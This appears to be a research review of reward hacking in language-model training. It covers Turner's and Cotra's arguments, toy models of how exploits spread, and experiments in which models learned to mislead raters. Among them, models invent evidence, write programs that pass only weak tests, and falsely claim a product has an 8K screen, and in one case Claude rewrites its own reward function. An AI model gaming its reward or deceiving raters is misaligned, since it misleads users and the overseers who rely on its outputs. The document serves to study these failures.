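Once the grader has scored a batch of the policy's answers, training moves the network's numbers in the direction given by the average, over those answers, of

(reward − average reward) × ∇ log π(answer)

Here π(answer) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and ∇ log π(answer) is the direction of change that would raise that probability fastest. This formula, the policy gradient, makes answers that scored above average more likely and answers that scored below average less likely, in proportion to the difference. An answer that the policy didn't write contributes nothing, though its probability can still change because similar answers share parts of the network.

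The policy may therefore never learn a rare exploit. Suppose an exploit earns full reward but the policy tries it only once in a million answers. A training run that samples 100,000 answers has about a one in ten chance of including it. If the policy tries the exploit once in a thousand answers, the same run will include it about 100 times. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends this point to motives, since reward can act only on the motives behind what the policy tries.

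### Reward as a signal, not a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) built a general objection on this mechanism, arguing that trained networks will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. He sees reward only as a signal that strengthens certain computations in the network, not as an expression of how good an outcome is, so what the network ends up pursuing depends on which computations were strengthened. He later limited the essay's scope to policy-gradient methods, which include the usual ones for language models.

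Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can't have both. In his example, where the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would take the reward and skip the pizza.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot's active computations concern rubbish, bins and gripping, so the update strengthens those. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, but its training has not strengthened any tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. Turner adds that a robot that already cared about tidying would have a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing and lead to less tidying.

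Some theorems guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest reward, but they assume conditions that real training doesn't meet, such as a learner that tries every possible action. Turner points out that if these theorems applied to people, anyone's learning process could force them to travel across the world for cocaine.

The usual counterargument is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of an animal's genes survive, without producing animals that pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

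That last reply is strong where raters are right, because accuracy and approval then occur together and training strengthens both. But on questions that most raters get wrong, the false answer gets the reward, so the update strengthens whatever produced it. This can happen even if the network has no representation of reward.

### An exchange about what gradient descent can find

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter who agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything. The commenter argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to score better by choosing the actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. Turner seemed to be saying that gradient descent can't find such a policy unless the network already thinks about reward. But by that reasoning, it's also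 puzzling that GPT-3, an early large language model, learned to process the meaning of words instead of just the statistical associations between them.

The commenter also doubted that exploration was the difficulty. Unless developers take extraordinary care over the reward, ordinary behaviour will sometimes earn the reward without completing the task, or complete the task without earning the reward, so the policy doesn't have to do anything unusual to encounter the difference. As for the comparison with evolution, people seem to have a fairly strong desire for healthy grandchildren, and more selection would presumably strengthen it.

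Turner answered that a better score gives a reason to expect an outcome but doesn't explain how training would produce it. A network learning to walk through a maze has to distinguish exits from walls, because the correct move depends on the difference, but it has no similar need to represent where the computer stores the reward. He also thought the GPT-3 comparison was weak, because training on text prediction gives the network an exact correction towards the right output and reinforcement learning doesn't.

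He then described an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, each worth 1 point, and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent can foresee that eating the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, it may avoid the maze, and training would then never change it. Another commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre, arguing that an agent that could predict how training would change it could also predict the 100 points and would go and get them, but neither of them ran the experiment.

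Turner's argument is much stronger for tampering with the reward than for misleading raters. A network would have to discover tampering, and might avoid it. But pretraining has already taught it to write confident mistakes and flattery by imitating people, who write both, so the commenter's point about exploration seems right for these behaviors.

### Reward hacking since the essay

Language models now often find unintended ways to score well, such as writing a test's expected outputs directly into a program. Turner disagrees with readers who took this as a refutation of his essay, because the term "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. A model may exploit a badly specified task, which is common but wasn't the subject of his essay. Or it may pursue the reward signal itself, which he still considers rare. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, in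 small steps, to rewrite its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he thought that an agent would form its main values before it learned about reward. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have a tendency to reason about it, which reinforcement learning could strengthen. That text also includes many stories in which clever AI systems chase reward, and the models may imitate those systems. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

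Turner's two kinds of behaviour are hard to tell apart in a model trained on human approval. A model that reliably gave raters false answers they approve over true ones they reject would be choosing reward over the task, and Turner's original definition explicitly doesn't require the model to represent reward. His newer prediction adds the condition that the system must try to influence the reward signal, by tampering with it or by deceiving whoever assigns it. Cotra's Alex would meet that condition, but a model that had merely picked up a habit of sounding sure would not.

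### Cotra on bias and luck in training

People commonly give two reasons to hope that training will produce an honest policy even where exploiting raters' errors would get more reward. One is inductive bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find some solutions more easily than others. The other is path dependence, in which a model that learns honest habits early may keep them.

In her *Appendices*, on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short. She would like to see researchers demonstrate such knowledge. For example, they might show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. Many such successes in different domains would change her views a lot, but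 she expects most people to agree that they would be very hard to produce.

Path dependence can also work against honesty. If Alex once edited the record of its actions before raters saw it and nobody noticed, the training update would strengthen whatever inclination led it to try. A later penalty might not reverse the change. Cotra considers such tampering more speculative than exploiting raters' biases, partly because people would punish it severely if they found out.

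She puts the burden of proof on the optimists, which seems fair when deciding whether to rely on a model's honesty. But whether training will reach the exploit also depends on how gradient descent behaves, particularly how quickly a rare strategy with a small advantage can become common.

### How long a small advantage takes

Imagine a policy that follows one of two strategies each time it answers. Honesty earns 0.9 on average and predicting the raters earns 1.0, as in the worked example earlier. At the start, the policy is honest 99.9 per cent of the time. Under a rule called exponential weights, every strategy has a weight, each step multiplies that weight by e^(step size × reward), and a strategy's share is its part of the total. Let t be the step size times the number of steps. Then

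odds of predicting the raters = (0.001 / 0.999) × e^(0.1t)

The policy uses the two strategies equally often when e^(0.1t) equals 999, so t is ln 999 / 0.1, or about 69. With a step size of 0.01, that takes about 6,900 steps. The change is barely visible at first and then fast. The policy predicts the raters in 1 per cent of its answers at t = 23, in half at t = 69 and in 99 per cent at t = 115.

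Exponential weights gives every strategy its full update, however rarely the policy uses it, but the policy gradient does not. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable score for each answer. Each step changes that score, on average, by the step size times the pressure in Shang and colleagues' analysis, which includes the answer's probability as a factor.

Rare strategies spread slowly because the policy seldom samples them. The table gives the value of t at which the two strategies become equally common under each rule.

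| Starting share of predicting the raters | Difference in reward | Exponential weights | Simple policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.1 | 69 | about 5,100 |
| One in a thousand | 0.01 | 691 | about 51,000 |
| One in a million | 0.1 | 138 | about 5 million |
| Zero | 0.1 | Never | Never |

The step sizes of the two rules aren't equivalent, so the figures are best compared down each column. Making the advantage ten times smaller makes the wait ten times longer under both rules. Making the strategy a thousand times rarer only doubles the wait under exponential weights, but multiplies it by about a thousand under the simple policy gradient. Raters who are wrong 1 per cent of the time offer a tenth of the advantage of raters who are wrong 10 per cent of the time, so better raters could delay exploitation past the end of training without removing the incentive.

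A real network follows neither rule exactly. An update on one question changes its behaviour on others, so a strategy that is rare on each question may still gain from being useful on many. Still, the general pattern does seem to hold in practice. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a forecast of how a behaviour will change during reinforcement learning, which multiplies a learning constant, the behaviour's prevalence beforehand and its average advantage in reward. The developers fitted the constant to one run and compared the forecasts of reward gains with the outcomes of 318 runs. They also used the same constant, with only measurements taken before reinforcement learning, to predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. But a grader could detect these misbehaviours. To forecast the growth of an exploit in a blind spot, a developer would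 need experts to measure how common it is at the start.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* adds a third option, failure. Doing the task faithfully works 80 per cent of the time and earns 0.8 on average, a hack always earns 1, and failure earns less than either. If the policy starts out equally likely to do the task faithfully and to hack, it learns to hack. If hacking is rare enough at the start, the policy first learns to do the task faithfully, because both options earn more than failure and it samples the faithful one far more often.

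That order doesn't last once failures have almost disappeared. A policy that is faithful 98 per cent of the time and hacks 2 per cent of the time averages a reward of 0.804. Faithful work now scores slightly below the average and hacking well above it, so every further update makes the hack more likely. In this toy model, the option with the highest reward always wins if training goes on long enough. Stopping earlier can preserve the faithful solution, but chance also matters. In some of Geodesic's simulated runs with small batches, the policy happened to sample the hack in the first few steps and learned it from a starting point that would have been safe on average.

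When two options earn the same reward, the one that was more common at the start tends to become dominant because it gets larger updates. Geodesic applies this to motives. A model may complete coding tasks because it is trying to help or because it is trying to score well. If both motives lead to the same programs, they earn the same reward, so whichever was more common before reinforcement learning tends to dominate. The difference appears only in new situations where the two motives lead to different actions.

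### Sycophancy that nobody rewarded

Training can also spread a habit that the reward ignores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price devised in 1970 for evolutionary biology. For any trait that someone can score by reading a question and its answer,

change in the trait's average level = covariance of ω and s

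where s is an answer's score on the trait and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose 30 per cent of answers contain flattery, and an update makes those answers 7 per cent more likely on average. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.021, so flattery rises to 32.1 per cent of answers. The reason for the 7 per cent doesn't matter. Flattery might have earned the reward, or it might only have appeared in answers that earned it for something else. If no answer contains flattery, the covariance is zero and the update can't introduce any.

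To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestions were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the condition, and the researchers ran each condition three times. They then gave the trained models 512 questions with wrong suggestions and checked whether changing the suggestion changed the answer.

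| Suggestions correct in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| 10% or 25% | None |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

Models trained without suggestions learned the arithmetic and got 99 per cent of the questions right. When suggestions were right 75 per cent of the time, two of the three runs settled on copying them, which earns an average reward of only 0.75, much less than the same model could have earned by learning the arithmetic. Training lasted only 100 updates, and more might have corrected this. The researchers' equation accounted for the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.016. Since the equation is true by definition for a trait of this kind, the match mainly confirms that they could estimate its terms from samples. They acknowledge that the equation explains past changes and can't by itself forecast the rest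 of a run.

The result is close to what Cotra asked for, a case in which gradient descent failed to find the policy with the highest reward, although nobody had predicted which runs would fail. It offers little support for the hope that such failures favour honesty, because these runs missed the highest reward by becoming sycophantic, even though the reward contained no errors.

### Whether varied training makes reward-seeking more likely

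A model could score well on each task through habits that suit that task, or by working out what the grader wants every time. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, offers a toy model of the competition between them. Let p be the chance that the model reasons about reward on a given attempt. Then

average reward = p × (average reward when it does) + (1 − p) × (average reward when it doesn't)

Each average on the right rises as the model practices that approach, and rises faster the more often the model uses it. On a single task, reasoning about reward can win out if it earns more reward from the start and the model's task-specific habits don't improve too quickly. It can also win out if it earns less at first but the model gets better at it fast enough.

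Training on more kinds of task favors reward-seeking if reasoning about reward carries over between tasks better than task-specific habits do. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 updates evenly among the kinds of task. With ten kinds, each task's own habits get 1,000 updates, and with 1,000 kinds, they get only ten. In both cases, all 10,000 updates could strengthen a habit of asking what the grader wants. In the toy model, reward-seeking wins above a critical number of tasks, which rises as reward-seeking's starting share falls. Each tenfold drop in that share multiplies the critical number by about the same factor.

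The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. For example, it treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and it assumes that getting better at a task does nothing to improve reward-seeking attempts at it. One commenter wanted the post's model to account for the extra reasoning that reward-seeking requires. If the AI still needs the ordinary skill after working out what the grader rewards, training may gain more from improving that skill. Another objection is that arithmetic, which has nothing to do with graders, also carries over well between tasks.

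*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026) gives a more formal account of how traits spread. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. This lets researchers test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The team tested the framework in several training set-ups.

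In 2022, Cotra and Turner both considered whether varied training might encourage a model to seek reward. Cotra granted that variety often helps. For example, an agent trained to collect gems that are always yellow may learn to chase yellow things, and varying the colour makes it more likely to learn to chase gems. But she argued that no simple rule of thumb covers a very wide mix of tricky tasks, and that asking how to get the most reward might work better than any such rule. Turner noted that a broad curriculum could reinforce reward-based thinking on every task but each specific skill on only one, though he added that it selects just as strongly for doing the tasks.

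In the gem example, variety teaches the agent about gems because gems are what the varied rewards have in common. With human feedback, if a developer varies the questions and the raters, the rewards have approval in common. For mistakes that nearly all raters share, variety would only make it clearer to the agent that reward depends on approval.

Reward-seeking is also only one of a family of simple motives that such training could favour equally, according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. Evidence of reward-seeking in real models is still mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports an effect in a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce it in the open model Olmo 3.

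Turner's objection therefore succeeds against the claims that exploitation is inevitable because it earns the highest reward and that a model trained on reward must end up with reward as its goal. A strategy that earns the highest reward can still go unlearned if the policy rarely samples it, if its advantage is small, or if training ends too soon. But these limits give little protection against ordinary faults in raters' judgment, such as a liking for confidence or agreement. A pretrained model already produces answers that benefit from these faults, sometimes in a large share of its samples, and that is enough for the policy gradient to start making them more common.

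## Experiments in which models became more convincing but not more correct

If feedback training makes confident mistakes more common, people should approve more wrong answers after training than before. Wen and colleagues measured this with human judges on two tasks and reported a large increase on both. Three other researchers later examined the code and found that, on one of the tasks, the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. The dispute is about what the model and its grader could know, and several other experiments have varied this.

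### More approval for the same accuracy

The first task was reading comprehension, using passages of about 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset. The model chose between two answers to a question about the passage and argued for its choice. The second task was programming, using problems from the APPS benchmark. Wen and colleagues started from small open models, Llama 2 7B for reading comprehension and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming. They trained each model on its task, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

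The experiment with questions used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind, and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. The experiment with programs used the two-test check that imitated the students' habits.

The researchers then sampled 250 problems for each task and had people judge the outputs, so they could tell blind spots from reward-model artefacts. For the questions, they hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

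| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, judges choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time. The false positive rate covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to the model failing different problems after training.

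The error rate rose for 71 per cent of judges in the first case, 76 per cent in the second and 90 per cent in the third, so a few unusually gullible judges don't explain it either. The judges also didn't try less hard with the trained model. They used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The programming result is statistically the weakest of the three, with a p-value of 0.049, because there were only ten judges.

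### How the outputs changed

When answering questions, the model invented evidence before and after reinforcement learning. Beforehand, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were consistent, the invented evidence was more plausible, and the errors in causal reasoning were subtler. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, which the judge cited as the reason for agreeing.

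Before reinforcement learning, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote. Afterwards, its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a judge wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the judge tried but only 26.8 per cent of the official tests. The program it wrote before this training passed 58.3 per cent, and the judge easily found the bug.

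The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely more on testing. These programs contained fewer of the mistakes judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The programs' tangled style is harder to explain than their ability to pass simple tests, because the models were rewarded for passing two simple tests but not for writing code that was difficult to read.

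Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded correctness itself, meaning the right choice on a question or a program that passed every test. Judges then assessed 160 of the 250 problems. Accuracy improved, while the judges' approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the questions, the model's arguments were generally unconvincing and judges often said they were unsure. On the programs, judges became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct. Reinforcement learning therefore made the models misleading only when the reward was also wrong.

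The researchers also tried to detect misleading outputs from the model's internal activity. Other researchers had trained a model to write flawed code in response to a trigger, and a probe could detect this sabotage almost perfectly. A similar probe did little better than chance on the model trained with ordinary feedback. One possible reason is that a model trained to sabotage code has to represent the difference between good and flawed code, while a model that has learned to write plausible programs may not represent which of them are wrong.

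### What the model and its grader could read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment but ended up questioning it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They first reran the question task with the original code and the general reward model, and again the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter in about 98 per cent of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. Even before reinforcement learning, the model had answered B 88.5 per cent of the time.

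The cause seemed to be a line of code that cut every passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages. It classified 88.6 per cent of the shortened training passages and 86.4 per cent of the shortened validation passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o answered more than 90 per cent of the questions correctly from the full passages, so its classifications are probably reliable enough for this purpose.

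The reward model had even less information, since it received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but none of the passage. When the policy can't find the answer, it has to guess, and the reward model can only score how well supported the guess sounds because it can't check it. The paper presented its method as standard and didn't mention either restriction.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts. They also rewrote the prompts to make the policy reason before answering and to tell the reward model to distrust any quotation that didn't match the passage word for word. With these changes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

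The rerun reversed the earlier result, but it covered only one of the three cases, because a single run took eight high-end processors about three days and the researchers had a small academic budget. They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the more accurate model's remaining mistakes were more convincing.

The three changes also make it hard to tell what caused the improvement. Chandna and colleagues therefore cut the passages again, for both the policy and the reward model, but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that the full passages mattered a great deal for learning the task. But the reward hacking didn't return, because they had defined it as training reward rising while accuracy fell, and accuracy didn't fall.

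This result counts against both sides. If the original finding disappears with a slightly newer model or somewhat different prompts, it may not hold for other models. But the result also contradicts the critics' claim that the missing text caused all of the hacking, since the text was still missing in this run. The critics' definition may also be too narrow. Wen and colleagues mainly reported that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same, which would also describe a model that stays at chance while its arguments become more convincing. Only human judges could have shown whether this happened.

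The model didn't become nearly as misleading in the control run, where the reward depended on the right answer, even though that run presumably used the same shortened passages. If it did, the harm came from combining the shortened passages with a reward model that couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### The reply and what remains

The original researchers replied in a section that Chandna and colleagues printed with their critique. They describe their work as a model organism, which is a system built with a known fault so that researchers can study its effects. They write that they designed the flaws in the reward but not the deception of human judges, because they never prompted, trained or rewarded the model to deceive anyone. They add that common software for reinforcement learning cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, even if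 the leading laboratories can. They left the passage out of the reward model's input to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article.

That last defence is only partly convincing. Real raters often judge claims about documents they haven't read, but the human judges in this experiment had the passage and three minutes to search it, so the reward model had considerably less information than the people it stood in for. Judges in the earlier studies that the researchers cite also had some help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. A rater's lack of time also doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the policy, which a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid.

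Both sides of the disagreement about intention accept that the reward was flawed and that nobody asked the model to mislead people. They differ on whether ordinary training has flaws this severe, and one experiment with small models can't establish that. Chandna and colleagues say they don't doubt the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

There is less reason to doubt the programming result. The code for that experiment also cut off the problem description in roughly 30 to 35 per cent of cases, and it limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit could have encouraged dense programs, which might explain why they became so hard to read. But the model saw most problem descriptions in full, and the control run shows that it could learn to write more correct programs when the reward depended on correctness. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat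 surprised if the cuts accounted for most of the effect on this task, though they didn't rerun the experiment.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the programming model's gain in approval came from judges accepting wrong solutions. The model solved about 35 per cent of the problems at the start. If the false positive rate rose by 18.3 points on the other 65 per cent, approval would rise by about 12 points, out of the 14.3 that the researchers observed. This is fairly good evidence that a model can learn to exploit its raters' systematic errors, but it comes from ten student judges and a reward that the researchers had modelled on those students' habits.

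### Persuasion as the only goal

Some researchers have deliberately trained models to persuade, which shows what happens to accuracy when the reward doesn't depend on it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each discussed political issues with one of 19 models that tried to change their minds. The researchers measured each person's opinion before and after the conversation, and used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 of the models' claims.

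One condition used a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. For open models, this increased the change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.89 points without a significant gain in persuasion.

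A two-point loss of accuracy is small, but choosing among a dozen replies is also fairly mild optimisation. Hackenburg and colleagues found a much larger loss between two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025. The later version was 3.50 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained either version, so the comparison can't show that human approval was the cause.

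The number of claims a model made mattered most, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models told to argue with facts and evidence were the most persuasive, but under that instruction only 62 per cent of the later GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy was apparently a by-product of making so many claims so quickly.

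In the conditions that the researchers identified as most persuasive, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was about one inaccurate claim per conversation. The listeners had no particular reason or opportunity to check, so additional claims made the models more persuasive whether or not they were true.

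A more capable model can become both more persuasive and more accurate if nothing rewards one at the expense of the other. Among open models that had all received the same conversational training, the larger ones were better at both.

### Arguing alone and arguing against an opponent

One way to give a judge more to check is to give the model an opponent. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used hard questions from QuALITY and a version of Llama 3 8B that could read the whole story. They trained the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts, and it saw only the passages of the story that the models quoted.

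In one method, two copies of the model defended different answers, and training rewarded each for convincing the judge. In the other, which the researchers call consultancy, a single model argued for an answer unopposed. The researchers assigned it the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. They describe this as a worst case of RLHF because the model is rewarded for winning approval even when its assigned answer is wrong.

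Both kinds of training made the models more convincing. The solo model's success rate rose from 36 to about 50 per cent. But the judge became 4 points more accurate as the debaters improved and no more accurate as the solo model did. The false positive rate for the solo model follows from these figures. With right and wrong answers equally common,

judge's accuracy = ½ × (approval of right answers + rejection of wrong answers)

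If approval rises overall and accuracy stays the same, approval must have risen equally for right and wrong answers. The judge's approval rate for wrong answers therefore rose by about 14 points.

Training also led the debaters to quote 96 per cent more words from the story and the solo model to quote 70 per cent fewer, though the second change was barely significant. Nearly everything the solo model quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. When a different AI judge, GPT-4o, assessed the same models, its verdicts on the debaters' success correlated almost perfectly with the first judge's (0.98), but the correlation for the solo models was only 0.51. Some of what the solo model had learned was evidently peculiar to its own judge and might not work on people.

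Most of the benefit of debate came from showing the judge the best evidence for each answer, rather than from each side exposing the other's mistakes, as debate's inventors had expected. The judge was right 68 per cent of the time after one solo argument, 75 per cent after solo arguments for both answers side by side, and 77 per cent after a real debate. Debates with no chance to reply worked equally well. A developer could provide the evidence for each answer without training models to debate. Arnesen and colleagues tested only reading comprehension, where a quotation can often settle the matter, and earlier studies of debates with human judges had mixed results.

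### Training solutions to be easy to check

Rewarding only correct answers avoids the incentive to persuade but can make the answers hard for people to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school mathematics problems. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family only on whether its final answer was correct, which they checked automatically. The model became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

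The researchers' alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then writes solutions in one of two roles. The helpful role gives the most reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role gives the most for incorrect solutions that convince it. The next round's verifier trains on these new deceptive solutions as well as the old ones.

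Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more correctly. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler and the contractors caught fewer of them, though the researchers warn that this part of the human study may have been flawed. The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained on correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

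They also tested rewarding a prover only for convincing the verifier, which is close to the situation in RLHF. They counted this attack as successful once the prover's accuracy dropped below 20 per cent. Verifiers about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by pretraining compute, remained vulnerable until the fourth round. Verifiers about a hundredth of its size resisted the attack from the second round onwards, for as long as it continued. So a reward for being convincing can be fairly safe if the verifier has been trained on enough deceptions and isn't too weak.

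However, using a larger verifier didn't always help. One as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. The method also requires questions with known answers, because the verifier has to learn which solutions are wrong. For questions without known answers, developers would have to hope that a verifier trained on mathematics was still reliable.

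### Feedback after the consequences

Sometimes a rater can't check an answer until later. Somebody who buys a television on a chatbot's advice, for example, soon finds out whether it has the promised resolution. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from before and after that discovery.

They built an artificial shop in which a chatbot could see a table of each product's features and the customer couldn't. The customer needed a particular feature, asked the chatbot about it, and either bought one of three products or left. The researchers scored the result as follows:

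- buying nothing: 0
- buying a product without the required feature: −1
- buying a suitable product: the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product cost $800 would score 0.8.

One chatbot was trained on ratings that customers gave right after the conversation, and the other on ratings they gave after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. A large Llama model played the customers and supplied the ratings, so the training data contained no human mistakes. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K screen, which none of the three products had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them had one, while the chatbot trained on later ratings told the truth.

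Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots on 200 people, who rated them from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, even though the first chatbot's customers would have been better off on average buying nothing. A developer relying on these initial ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

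The researchers simulated the outcomes in training because letting real customers make bad purchases would be slow and unethical. They argue that the simulation needn't be accurate to remove the incentive to exaggerate, as long as the chatbot's claims can't influence it. If the simulated television lacks 8K regardless of what the chatbot says, the chatbot gains nothing by lying about it. The method is harder to apply when the consequences take years or have many causes, as with medical or career advice.

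### When training favours the truth

These experiments differ in whether the policy had access to the truth and in how much of it the grader could check.

| Experiment | Did the policy have the information? | What could the grader check? | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, questions | Usually not | How the argument sounded | Judges accepted more wrong answers |
| Chandna and colleagues, full passages | Yes | The argument against the passage | Accuracy rose by 23 points |
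| Wen and colleagues, programs | Usually | Two simple tests | Judges accepted more wrong programs |
| Wen and colleagues, programs, control | Usually | All the tests | Accuracy rose |
| Arnesen and colleagues, arguing alone | Yes | Quotations chosen by one side | The judge accepted more wrong answers |
| Arnesen and colleagues, debate | Yes | Quotations chosen by both sides | The judge became more accurate |
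| Liang and colleagues, immediate ratings | Yes | Almost nothing | Customers made worse purchases |
| Liang and colleagues, later ratings | Yes | Whether the purchase was suitable | Customers made better purchases |

Training made the models more accurate, or at least more useful, when the policy had the information and the grader could check it, because being right was then the easiest way to earn reward. A policy without the information could improve its score only by arguing better. This was the case in the original question task, so that task is weak evidence about a capable model that could have answered correctly.

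But giving the policy the truth was not enough to make it truthful. The shop's chatbot could read in its table that no product had an 8K screen, but training on immediate ratings still taught it to claim that one did. The programming model learned to write programs that passed easy tests, though it could have learned to write more correct ones. These two results are the closest to the situation Cotra describes, in which a model has access to the truth but gets more reward for something else. In both, the outcome depended mainly on what the grader could check.

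Checking can also be partial. The two-test reward in the programming task detected many bad programs and failed only on the kind of mistake that simple tests miss. A developer who improves the grader should therefore expect the remaining errors to shift to kinds it still doesn't detect.

No experiment has varied the two conditions separately on one task and then asked people to judge the results. For the reading questions, this would take four training runs, one for each combination of a policy given the full or shortened passage and a reward model given the passage or not. Chandna and colleagues have done two of these runs, one in which both models had the full text and one in which neither did. The most informative missing run would give the policy the full passage and the reward model none of it, because many developers will face that situation when their models have information their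 raters lack.

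## Rater-pleasing habits versus reasoning about the grader

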